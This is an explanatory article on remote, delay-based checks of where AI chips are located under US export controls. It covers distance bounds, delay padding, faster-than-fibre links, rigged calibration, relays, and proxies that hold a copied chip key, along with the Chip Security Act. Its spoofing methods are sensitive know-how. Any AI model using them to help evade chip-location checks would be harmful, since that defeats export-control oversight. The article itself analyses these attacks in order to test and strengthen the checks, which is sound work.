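# Testing whether delay-based location checks on AI chips can be spoofed

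## How timing a chip's replies can show where it is

A delay-based location check estimates a computer chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from somewhere near. Most of the research behind the method concerned cloud storage, where a customer might suspect a provider of moving data abroad to save money. More recently, researchers who work on export controls have proposed it for AI chips, the processors used in data centres to train and run AI models.

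The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers evade the rules. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that smugglers usually go through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range of tens of thousands to one million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, has no reliable way to track a chip after its first export. A location check that the chip could answer from wherever it is running would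 help, if smugglers could not fool it.

### One check, step by step

The verifier, which may be the chip's vendor, a regulator or an auditor, runs the check and judges the result. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations, often in ordinary commercial data centres. The verifier has no particular reason to trust the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange between the servers and the chip.

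The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark, and the landmark sends it a challenge, which should be an unpredictable random number. If the owner knew the number beforehand, the chip could sign it in advance, and another machine near the landmark could send back the signed number with almost no delay.

The chip signs the challenge with a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, and sends the result back. This is a form of attestation, in which a chip uses a key inside its hardware to sign a statement proving its identity and state. Without the signature, the reply would show only that something near the landmark had answered. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that advanced AI chips already contain such keys, so vendors could probably add the check through a firmware update, with no new hardware.

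When the reply arrives, the landmark stops its clock and checks the signature. The elapsed time, called the round-trip time (RTT), covers the journey out, the journey back, and the time the chip and its host machine take to produce the reply. In some designs, the chip sends the timed message itself and includes its own clock reading, so the check depends on trusting a clock in the owner's building. If the landmark does all the timing, the check no longer depends on that clock, but a chip that shuts itself down when it cannot confirm its location would still need to track the time since its last confirmation.

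The verifier then multiplies half the RTT by the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The result is a distance bound, the farthest the chip could be from the landmark. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a chip is usually much closer than its bound. Schemes that estimate the actual distance have to allow for this. Some use one fixed ratio of delay to distance, and others fit the conversion to local network conditions.

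One landmark places the chip within a circle on the map. With several landmarks, the simplest method is to draw all the circles and keep the area where they overlap. O'Gara and colleagues also describe schemes that use probabilities based on past measurements instead of circles, and one that picks three landmarks around the claimed position and tests whether the chip is inside the triangle they form. The verifier can repeat the process many times, which makes it harder for an owner to fake one location consistently.

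The verifier learns little else from the exchange and gets no access to the data the chip is processing. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip can answer only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the check misses any diversion during shipping until the chip comes online. An owner can also block the messages, so any real scheme needs a rule for interpreting a missing reply.

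### Two questions that need different tests

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne, distinguishes the general geolocation problem, which is to find where a chip is, from the anti-smuggling geolocation problem, which is only to rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country. Much of the later writing draws on this paper.

The paper's worked example applies real ping times between data centres to two imaginary chips. The first chip is in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal between them takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which means the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, so it cannot be in China. A Japanese company also bought the second chip, but resold it to a restricted Chinese firm that runs it in Shanghai. A signal from there to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka.

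Neither result gives a position. The circle around Osaka for the Tokyo chip includes part of North Korea, which Brass and Aarne rule out because they consider the country's internet links too poor for so quick a reply. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about networks and does not follow from the timing. The Shanghai result is weaker still, because its 4,848 km circle covers all of Japan as well as most of China, and a chip in Tokyo on a bad enough connection would produce the same number. The verifier can conclude only that the chip may be in China and that someone should investigate.

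An owner can slow a chip's replies on purpose, which is known as delay padding. If the verifier wants to estimate the chip's position, adding the same delay to replies to every landmark blurs the estimate, and adding different delays for different landmarks can move it to another region. If the verifier wants only to rule out China, padding doesn't help a smuggler, because a slow chip fails the check. IAPS suggests a hard limit, under which the verifier treats a chip as possibly being in a restricted place if a reply takes longer than a set number of milliseconds. To pass, a smuggler has to make replies arrive sooner than they should, which padding cannot do. The limit also fails legitimately located chips with slow connections.

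Estimating a chip's position and checking whether it is inside its permitted area require different measures. For a position estimate, the natural measure is the distance between the estimated and true positions, and how far an attacker can increase it. For an area check, the relevant measures are how often it passes a chip that is outside the area (a false acceptance) and how often it fails a chip that is inside (a false rejection). A vendor could report a small average error in kilometres and still have a high false acceptance rate, because the average mostly reflects ordinary customers, not smugglers trying to deceive the check.

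When a chip is near a border, ruling out the country on the other side takes almost as much precision as locating the chip. For a chip in Gdansk, Poland, a test would have to rule out the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. Ruling out China for a chip in Brazil takes hardly any precision. A single worldwide score would hide how much the required precision varies with the chip's location.

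In an intermediate case, a registry lists an address for each chip and the verifier checks whether the reply's timing is consistent with that address. Some of the cloud-storage research worked this way and accepted a match even if the timing also fitted other places. That is not enough for export controls if one of those places is forbidden.

### Why not satellites or IP addresses?

By IAPS's figures, a GPS receiver can fix its position to about 3 metres in good conditions, while delay-based methods are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from radio signals and then reports it, so a chip's owner, who controls everything around the receiver, could feed it false signals. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost researchers about $200, and another in which a University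 of Texas at Austin team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. GPS signals also often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

Looking up an IP address fails for a similar reason. Computers use these addresses to route traffic, and public records link them to places, but a virtual private network or other proxy gives the traffic somebody else's address. Methods that rely on nearby wifi networks or phone masts have the same weakness. IAPS cites an attack on such methods that was demonstrated for under $120.

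Neither price comes from an attack on an AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues think that newer satellite services, such as the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo system, may resist forgery better and could supplement timing where a chip is close to a restricted country. Owners would have to install antennas, and defeating an attacker who records genuine signals and replays them might require a secure clock near the chip. IP records and traces of the route traffic takes are also still somewhat useful as a cross-check. If an address belongs to one country and the delay fits only another, the mismatch is worth investigating.

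Timing has a fairly narrow advantage over GPS. An owner who controls a GPS receiver's surroundings can make it report any place on Earth. With timing, the verifier makes the measurement, and the owner can delay the chip's replies but cannot make them arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. This holds only if the right chip is answering and the landmark is trustworthy.

### What an attacker can alter, and who would try

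An attacker has four things to work on: the path, the delay, the identity of the responder and the landmark.

The network path may be faster than the verifier assumed. Dark fibre, which is leased optical fibre outside the public internet, avoids many of the detours and queues that slow ordinary traffic, so a distant chip using it looks closer than it is. The owner can also lengthen the delay at will. The responder may be the wrong device if somebody has extracted the chip's key and copied it to a machine near the landmark. The right chip may also be answering from far away through a relay, which forwards the challenge and returns the reply. The landmark is itself a server, so an intruder who controls its clock can falsify the measurement. IAPS notes that a landmark inside the adversary's own country is especially exposed, since agents there could physically access it.

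IAPS found that the older research mostly assumed, often without saying so, that nobody would rent a faster line. This was presumably because a storage provider trying to cut costs had little reason to rent one, but a smuggler with a large stock of restricted chips may well have a reason.

Some chip owners would put more effort into cheating than others. Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary, taken from an earlier paper by Aarne, Fist and Withers. A minimally adversarial owner, such as an American technology company, spends little on cheating and badly wants to avoid discovery. A covertly adversarial owner, such as an international shell company, will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery. An openly adversarial owner, such as a rogue state, spends very heavily and does not care who finds out.

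Chip smuggling through shell companies seems to be mostly covert. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers after the real equipment had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The class of adversary also changes what counts as a successful attack. If a spoofed chip passes the check but leaves an odd pattern in the timing records, that may be a serious failure for a covert owner, because the pattern can start an investigation. An open adversary loses nothing unless the verifier can respond, for example by withholding a licence that the chip needs to run. IAPS expects even an imperfect check to deter minimally adversarial owners and probably covert ones, and to raise costs for the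 rest. This expectation is a reasonable judgement rather than a test result.

### The Chip Security Act

Testing has become more pressing because Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill against chip smuggling. The bill's wording has loosened a good deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original Senate text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require chip security mechanisms that "implement location verification", without specifying a technique. Avellar and Grunewald were still quoting that phrase in September 2026, but by then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved different wording.

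The committee backed a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce would choose from about four options, including periodic on-site audits and ping-based location verification, the bill's term for delay-based methods. A revised text of June 2026 from the House Rules Committee (2026) has a clause headed "varying mechanisms permitted". The Act itself would therefore no longer require location verification, and a vendor might be able to comply without timing a chip's replies.

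The Act is moving through Congress as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version would probably include the Act, and in November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) confirmed that it did. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that in early December Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act in the final package, and that the package's chip bills had changed little. At that point the Act was very likely to become law, but negotiators had not released the text and Congress had not passed the package.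 According to Eastland, the Act will direct Commerce to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so the choice of method seems to remain open.

The industry's main technical objection is that the tracking requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, put it in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its own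 software for tracking processors' locations. Foster's account concerns only whether Nvidia can build a location check, not whether a smuggler can fool it.

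## What the speed of light proves and what it leaves open

To fool a delay-based check, a smuggler has to get around an inequality that assumes a maximum signal speed and a minimum time for producing the reply. The strength of the check depends on the values the verifier chooses for these two limits.

### Deriving the distance bound

Suppose the chip is *d* kilometres from the landmark. The challenge travels at least *d* kilometres to reach the chip, and the reply travels at least *d* kilometres back. In between, the chip and its host spend some time producing the reply. If no signal can go faster than *v*, and nobody could produce a valid reply in less than *p*, then

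RTT ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*

and rearranging this gives the distance bound:

*d* ≤ *v* × (RTT − *p*) / 2

The outbound and return journeys can take different times, because the bound depends only on their total. A detour on the way back lengthens the RTT and loosens the bound but never makes it false. Every reply gives a valid bound, so the landmark can repeat the exchange and keep the quickest reply, which gives the tightest bound.

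Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. After the verifier subtracts processing time, each millisecond of RTT therefore allows a maximum distance of 150 km at vacuum speed or 100 km at fibre speed. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed replies from rented cloud machines and calculated distances using fibre speed. The fastest reply from one machine, which had an Nvidia B200 chip, took 0.79 ms, placing it within 79 km of the landmark. At vacuum speed, the limit would be just under 120 km.

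Subtracting too much processing time from the measured delay can shrink the circle until it excludes the chip's true position. The safe amount to subtract is the shortest time in which anyone could produce a valid reply, including an owner who has tuned or replaced everything around the chip. An average from ordinary customers will be too long. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but it makes the circle larger than necessary.

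*AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the signature takes either less than 1 ms or a constant time. If a verifier subtracted a full millisecond for work that a determined owner could do almost instantly, the distance bound would be 150 km too small. This is barely a problem for some designs. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) puts the chip's encryption work at about 10 microseconds, so its verifier could subtract nothing and the bound would be only about 1.5 km too large.

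The LessWrong post also proposes a way to correct for congestion. The verifier would send an ordinary ping to the chip's reported internet address and subtract its time from that of the signed exchange. But the owner can delay the ordinary ping, so that the verifier subtracts more and a chip running elsewhere appears to be at the reported address. The post mentions this risk and suggests comparing the ping with those of other addresses on the same network, which helps only if the owner does not control those too.

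The bound also assumes that the landmark's registered position is correct. One of the 169 public measurement points that replied in Alpay and Alpay's test recorded an RTT of under a millisecond, though its registered location was much too far away for that to be possible. They concluded that the registered location was wrong and discarded the reading.

### Why only vacuum speed is a physical limit

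No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, so a circle based on 300 km per millisecond remains valid however much an attacker spends. The 200 km per millisecond figure is the speed of light in glass, and an attacker can use a faster medium.

Writing on the subject often blurs the difference between the speed of light in a vacuum and the slower speed of signals in fibre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Scott Best of the chip company Rambus, who says that the internet can carry a ping at only about two-thirds the speed of light. That fairly describes the internet, but a smuggler can use a private link instead. Alpay and Alpay call the fibre speed conservative, which is true for ordinary traffic because it rarely takes the shortest route. They also argue that a dishonest host cannot make replies arrive sooner than the signal's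 true travel time, but this only supports a circle calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum.

Radio and laser links carry signals through air or space at very nearly the vacuum speed of light. Hollow-core fibre, which guides light along an air-filled channel, comes close to that speed. Over any of these links, a chip 1,400 km away could reply about as quickly as ordinary fibre would allow from 933 km. A circle based on fibre speed would then exclude the chip's actual location, so it would not be a valid upper bound on the chip's distance.

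Light takes 5 ms to travel 1,000 km through straight, ordinary fibre and 3.3 ms in a vacuum, so a faster medium saves at most 1.7 ms over that distance each way. IAPS suspects that attacks using a faster medium might not be feasible, because the equipment that moves a signal from fibre to laser or radio and back adds delay. It also thinks that route traces and internet providers' logs might expose the unusual path. O'Gara and colleagues still consider faster replies more worrying than slower ones, and they name satellite connections as one possible means. Few smugglers are likely to build such a link, given the cost and effort, but a verifier who relies on fibre speed is relying on that judgement.

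Dark fibre is still glass, so it cannot beat a bound based on 200 km per millisecond, but it can beat a conversion that assumes ordinary internet delays. IAPS traces one packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a straight-line distance of about 7,500 km. A verifier who calibrated on that route would count each millisecond of one-way travel as about 136 km. A signal on a perfectly straight fibre over the same 7,500 km would take 37.5 ms, so the verifier would place the chip only about 5,100 km away. Fitting the conversion to local network conditions makes the estimate more precise for honest chips, but it also lets anyone with a faster line than the local average appear closer than they are.

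### A slow reply proves nothing

A short round-trip time (RTT) proves that the chip is near, but a long one is consistent with either a near or a far chip. Alpay and Alpay therefore call RTT "one-sided evidence" and point out that a high RTT from a permitted area is not evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden one.

Ordinary networks produce very long delays even without an attacker. IAPS gives an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km and back in 356 ms. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a 356 ms reply doesn't rule out any location.

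Delay padding adds time, so it can only make the circles larger. However the owner pads the replies, the chip's true position stays inside every circle, and so inside the area where they overlap. Suppose the verifier checks only whether a circle around Osaka excludes China. If a chip in Shanghai delays its replies, the circle grows to cover more of China, and the chip fails the check by a wider margin.

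A chip's owner can distort a position estimate by delaying replies, because the calculation converts longer delays into greater distances. AI Frontiers notes that slowed replies would probably give a suspiciously broad range of possible locations, but this applies mainly when the owner delays all replies equally.

Faster replies can also mislead a position estimate, depending on where the landmarks are. IAPS reasons that if landmarks surround the chip evenly, speeding up all the replies shrinks the estimated area around the chip's true position, which wouldn't help a smuggler. But in every paper it surveyed that used internet landmarks to locate a device, the device was near an edge of the estimated area. In that case, faster replies would probably shift the estimate towards the main group of landmarks and make the verifier more confident in the wrong location. IAPS found no published calculation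 of how much time an attacker could save.

Padding can help a distant chip pass a nearness test only if the verifier sets the time limit by measuring the owner's own replies. The owner can then slow those replies during the measurement and stop slowing them afterwards. Adding 2 ms this way would let the chip be up to 300 km farther away, if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. O'Gara and colleagues list manipulated calibration among the possible attacks, and Rajaraman and colleagues describe calibrating their limit without interference from the owner as an open problem. A limit calculated from the map distance between the landmark and the forbidden border does not have this weakness.

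### The Osaka example at vacuum speed

In the IAPS example, a signal takes 4.665 ms to travel one way between the Tokyo chip and the Osaka landmark, so at fibre speed the chip must be within 933 km of the landmark. The two cities are only about 400 km apart. Straight fibre would have taken 2 ms, and routing and equipment account for the rest of the delay.

The Chinese territory closest to Osaka is near Hunchun, where China meets Russia and North Korea, about 960 km away. The fibre-speed circle therefore ends less than 30 km short of China. To match the Tokyo chip's reply, a link from Hunchun would need to average only about 206 km per millisecond, 3% more than the assumed 200, which is a rounded figure. The circle also includes a small part of Russia's Pacific coast near Nakhodka, roughly 910 km from Osaka. IAPS was testing for China, but it also lists Russia as a restricted country.

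At vacuum speed the radius is 1,400 km, so the circle covers the mainland Chinese cities of Hunchun, Shenyang and Dalian. It also just covers Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka and is where IAPS places its smuggled chip. On the physical limit alone, the honest chip's reply therefore does not rule out Shanghai.

The attack would still be hard. An attacker in Shanghai could match the Tokyo chip's delay only if the signal averaged about 292 km per millisecond over the whole path, or 97% of the speed of light, and lost no time in any equipment. Even a perfectly straight line of ordinary fibre would take 6.8 ms, which is too slow. The speed needed from Hunchun is more realistic, but most of that route is open sea, with nowhere to put radio masts, so an attacker would need satellites or a new undersea cable. IAPS's conclusion that the Tokyo chip is not in China is still very likely to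 be right, but it depends on what links exist across the Sea of Japan, and a verifier should record its assumption about those links along with the result.

The verifier could also remove the assumption by getting a faster reply. Excluding Hunchun at vacuum speed requires a reply within 6.4 ms, and the reply in the example took 9.33 ms. A reply over straight fibre from Tokyo would take only 4 ms. IAPS used average ping times, so keeping the quickest of many replies would reduce the delay somewhat, and a better route would reduce it further. The simplest solution is a landmark in Tokyo, which IAPS left out for the sake of the exercise. Tokyo is about 1,080 km from the nearest Chinese territory, so a reply to that landmark within 7.2 ms would rule out China even at vacuum speed, and a chip in the same city would have that long to reply.

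### How many honest chips would fail

With Osaka as the only landmark, a vacuum-speed bound would falsely reject the Tokyo chip. After "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real ping times, IAPS suggests that such bounds might fail honest chips "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases".

This estimate is very tentative. IAPS does not say which cities or landmarks it tried, how many pairs it tested or what limit it applied, so nobody can reproduce the figure. The rate would also change with the placement of the landmarks. The Tokyo chip, for example, fails with a landmark in Osaka but would probably pass with one in Tokyo. Avellar and Grunewald, writing two years later, still rely on the IAPS paper for the method and give no newer rate. The estimate is still a good reason to measure false rejections before deploying a check.

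IAPS suggests that calibrating the delays for each landmark might reduce the failures. If that means assuming a slower signal, more honest chips pass, but so can an attacker with a faster line. Moving landmarks closer reduces false rejections without this drawback. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips, notes that a landmark very close to a chip could make the measurement very precise, and that the landmark might be another chip with the same hardware. The verifier would then also need to be sure of the second chip's location.

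### Timing slack

Any working check has to tolerate some delay. The verifier sets a cut-off, the longest RTT that still passes, and puts it high enough for honest chips to meet even when the network is slow. Timing slack is the gap between this cut-off and the fastest reply an attacker could produce. The attacker can use the gap to hide distance, because a reply that would have arrived early can come from farther away and still pass:

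hidden distance ≤ *v* × slack / 2

One millisecond of slack hides up to 150 km at vacuum speed, or 100 km over ordinary fibre.

Rajaraman and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, simulated how much slack a 5G mobile connection would leave. Their design builds a 5G radio and an encryption engine into the chip's package, so the reply never passes through the owner's host machine. The landmark is a private 5G base station that a licensed carrier runs at the data centre. They compared low-latency 5G with ordinary 5G in 20 simulated cells, with 1,000 checks in each, and set the cut-off so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass. They had no figure for the attacker's fastest reply, so they used the fastest honest one. The vacuum-speed row below applies the same formula at 300 km per millisecond.

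| | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G (5G CATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Cut-off | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Estimated slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hidden distance at fibre speed | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Hidden distance at vacuum speed | about 5,890 km | 390 km |
| Relay length from which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

Because the estimate uses the fastest honest reply, it could be too low or too high. An attacker with better equipment might reply sooner than any honest chip and hide more distance than estimated. But most relayed replies will be slower than the fastest honest one and will hide less. The figure for ordinary 5G depends on two unusually fast replies out of 20,000. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the formula as an empirical estimate and not a security guarantee.

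With a simulated fibre relay added, the low-latency service behaved much as the formula predicts. The cut-off rejected 1% of replies at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km. Ordinary 5G did not follow the formula, because a device on that service has to wait for its turn to transmit, which came once every 10 ms in the simulation. A reply that arrives a few milliseconds late can often still go out in the same turn, so the relay adds little to the total delay. A 750 km relay should have added 7.5 ms, but it added less than 1 ms to the median, and even at 1,000 km the cut-off rejected only 0.4% of replies. The formula assumes that every added millisecond shows up in the RTT, so an evaluator who wants to know how much distance a check can miss has to insert a real delay and measure the result.

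Repeated checks reduce the distance an attacker can hide. The Texas A&M team also tried a rule that flags any chip with nine or more late replies in its last 1,000. On the low-latency service, it flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay and 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay, but none of the 20 honest chips. A relay short enough to pass most single checks still causes more late replies than an honest chip would have, and the difference becomes detectable over 1,000 replies. The team acknowledges that 20 honest runs are too few to establish a false alarm rate. The simulated cells also carried no other traffic, and the attacker only added a fixed length of fibre.

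If the penalty for failing a check is severe, the verifier has to raise the cut-off to protect honest chips, which gives attackers more slack. An earlier design, PowerCATS, permanently erases a chip's key after a failed check. In the simulation, that rule would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips on the low-latency service within 1,000 checks, even though each check had only a one in 1,000 chance of failing. 5G CATS instead suspends a chip until it next passes a check, so the cut-off can stay tight.

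### When a landmark is close enough

IAPS gives a condition for whether a landmark can rule out a restricted country. A location *L* is "in-coverage" if the shortest distance from *L* to restricted territory is greater than *D*, the distance bound. IAPS does not say whether *L* is the chip's location or the landmark's. The condition guarantees that the chip is outside restricted territory only if *L* is the landmark's location, because the circle of possible chip locations is centred on the landmark.

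Near a border, the verifier has to base the time limit on the landmark's distance from the border, not the chip's. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the border and the landmark is 50 km from it. If the limit allows a signal to travel 100 km each way, a chip 50 km inside the forbidden country can also reply in time. At vacuum speed, the longest safe round-trip time is twice the landmark's distance from the border, divided by 300 km per millisecond, plus any unavoidable processing time.

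An honest chip must also be able to meet this limit. Its reply will usually travel by fibre, while the attacker's might travel at vacuum speed, so even with perfect routing the chip can be only two-thirds as far from the landmark as the border is. Equipment delays reduce this distance further. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated an attacker 3,000 km from the verifier's server, with a reply that travels at the speed of light and no equipment delays. The two-thirds rule would allow an honest chip to be 2,000 km from the server by fibre, but in the simulation it could be at most 1,410 km away.

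Seoul is a much harder case. According to *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a server there is 38 km from North Korea, so the RTT can be at most 0.25 ms at vacuum speed or 0.38 ms at fibre speed. Even with straight fibre and no processing time, an honest chip would have to be within 25 km of the server to meet the vacuum limit. At the post's less ideal figure of 0.03 ms per kilometre travelled, it would have to be within about 4 km. Even the low-latency 5G service leaves 2.60 ms of slack, about ten times the vacuum limit.

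A Seoul landmark would be even less useful for a chip elsewhere in South Korea. The post cites a typical round-trip time of 10 ms between Microsoft's cloud regions in the centre and south of the country. That gives a circle with a radius of 1,500 km at vacuum speed or 1,000 km at fibre speed, and both circles include all of North Korea and part of China.

Ruling out China from Seoul is more practical when the chip is also in Seoul. The nearest Chinese territory is about 390 km away, so light in a vacuum would take 2.6 ms to make the round trip. A chip in Seoul with a good local connection should be able to reply faster than that. The verifier could treat such a reply as proof that the chip is not in China, but would need other evidence, such as North Korea's poor internet links, to rule out North Korea.

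## Whether the right chip is answering: relays, proxies and copied identities

A distance bound limits how far away the responder can be, but it does not identify the responder. If a machine in Tokyo can produce a reply that only one chip should be able to produce, the verifier learns where the machine is but nothing about the chip. Cryptographers were working on this problem in the late 1980s, mainly for door-access and identity cards.

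### Distance bounding and its frauds

Suppose a door opens when a card correctly answers a cryptographic challenge. A thief with a radio stands at the door, and an accomplice with another radio stands near the cardholder, who may be in a different city. The radios relay the door's challenge to the card and the card's answer back to the door. Stronger encryption would not help, because the thieves never learn the card's key and every message the door receives is genuine. The only sign of the attack is the extra delay, and ordinary time limits are too loose to reveal it. Under ISO 14443, a standard for contactless cards, a card can make the reader wait up to 4.949 seconds, which is long enough for a relay between any two points on Earth.

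Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, gave the first protocol that measures this delay precisely. They had presented it at a cryptography conference the year before. It keeps the slow cryptography out of the timed part:

1. The card chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the reader a commitment, which is a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The reader sends random bits one at a time. The card compares each with its next secret bit and immediately answers 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The reader times every answer.
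3. The card reveals its secret bits and signs the whole list of challenges and answers. The reader checks the signature, the commitment and the times.

With a relay, every answer arrives late. An attacker at the door who cannot wait for the real card has to guess each answer, with a one in two chance of being right. Over 20 rounds, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is less than one in a million.

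A landmark can use a simpler exchange than a door card reader. At a door, a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm, so the card has to answer a single bit with almost no processing. Checking which side of a border a chip is on only requires timing to within a fraction of a millisecond, so the landmark can send a long random number in one packet, and an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right reply.

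The thieves' attack is known as mafia fraud. With an AI chip, the chip's owner would run the relay. The chip follows the protocol and signs whatever challenge reaches it, but the challenge from the landmark has travelled much farther than expected.

In distance fraud, the cardholder cheats by having a distant card send its answers early, so that they arrive when a nearby card's answers would. Brands and Chaum's protocol prevents this because each answer depends on a challenge that the card must receive first. An unpredictable challenge also prevents an AI chip from answering early.

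Terrorist fraud, in which the cardholder helps an accomplice at the door without giving away the card's long-term key, is harder to prevent. In the protocol above, the cardholder could give the accomplice just the secret bits, let the accomplice answer the timed challenges, and sign the list afterwards. Brands and Chaum left this problem open. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) extended the Brands and Chaum protocol to address it. In the extended version, anyone who holds everything needed for the timed answers can also work out the long-term key, so a cardholder who helps an accomplice permanently gives away the card's identity.

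That deters people who would be harmed by being impersonated, but a smuggler would want a second copy of a chip's key. For AI chips, the protection therefore has to come from hardware that does not release the long-term key or any temporary secret used in the timed answers.

### A relay adds delay, but a copied key does not

If a smuggler moves the chip to Shanghai, about 1,760 km from the Tokyo landmark, and puts a relay beside the landmark, the round trip to the chip still takes at least 11.7 ms at vacuum speed, or 17.6 ms over perfectly straight fibre. Both times exceed the 7.2 ms limit that rules out China, so the chip fails however good the relay equipment is. A relay works only over distances short enough for the added delay to fit within the timing slack.

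If the smuggler has copied the chip's key to an ordinary computer beside the landmark, this proxy can sign the challenge itself and reply in under a millisecond. The signature is valid, and the distance bound is correct for the copied key, which is within 150 km of the landmark. A stricter time limit would make no difference. The chip itself can run in Shanghai without contacting a landmark. The proxy only has to sign numbers, so it needs no AI chip, and one cheap server could answer for thousands of chips.

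Timing shows where the signing key is, which is the chip's location only if the key has never left the chip. A later IAPS proposal, which builds on Brass and Aarne's paper, claims that VPNs and proxies "cannot defeat the verification system" because they usually add delay. This is right for a proxy that only forwards traffic, but wrong for one that holds the key and can sign responses itself.

In the original IAPS paper, Brass and Aarne explicitly assumed that the chip can keep its secret key confidential. They left the key's type and location, and the authentication protocol, for later work.

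### Slow attestation and fast timing

If the chip signs each challenge with its long-term key, the RTT includes the signing time. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) discusses the cuckoo attack, in which malicious software on one computer forwards an attestation request to a security chip in another. The paper rejects distance bounding as a defence, partly because signing times vary too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds.

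A location check on AI chips has to tell countries apart, so it can tolerate much larger timing errors than a check on two computers that may be on the same desk, where nanoseconds matter. *simTPM* (2019), which puts a security module on a phone's SIM card, considers a distance-bounding threshold of 721 microseconds. If an attacker could cut the card's processing time to nothing, the card could pass from up to 108 km away. That threshold would be too loose to show that the card is in the phone, but it might be tight enough for a national border.

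A full attestation is slower than a bare signature, because the chip also has to gather measurements of its firmware and put them in a report. If the time this takes varies by even 10 ms, the variation could hide up to 1,500 km of distance, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The usual solution is to do the slow part in advance. The chip creates a temporary session key and certifies it with its long-term key. The landmark checks the certificate before it starts sending random numbers. The chip answers each number with a short code, which it calculates from the session key in microseconds.

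A protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, which *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) uses as a standard example, works in a similar way. The card and the reader already share a secret key. They exchange random numbers, and both use the key to calculate two answer bits for each challenge. In the timed phase, each challenge bit determines which of the two answers the card sends, so the card only has to look it up.

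By the time the reader starts its clock, the card holds a list of every answer it could give. For 64 challenges, the list is 128 bits (16 bytes) long. Terrorist fraud is possible again, because anyone who obtains the list can stand beside the reader and answer correctly without knowing the long-term key.

A session key creates the same weakness if it sits in the host machine's ordinary memory. The owner could relay the slow, untimed certification to the chip in Shanghai, copy the resulting session key to a proxy in Tokyo, and let the proxy handle the timed exchange, all without the long-term key leaving the chip. Replacing the session key every minute wouldn't help, since the owner could copy each new one. A session key helps link the timed exchange to the attested chip only if the chip creates and uses it inside protected hardware that will not release it. The certificate must also confirm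 this, because a verifier cannot otherwise tell a protected session key from one that the host generated.

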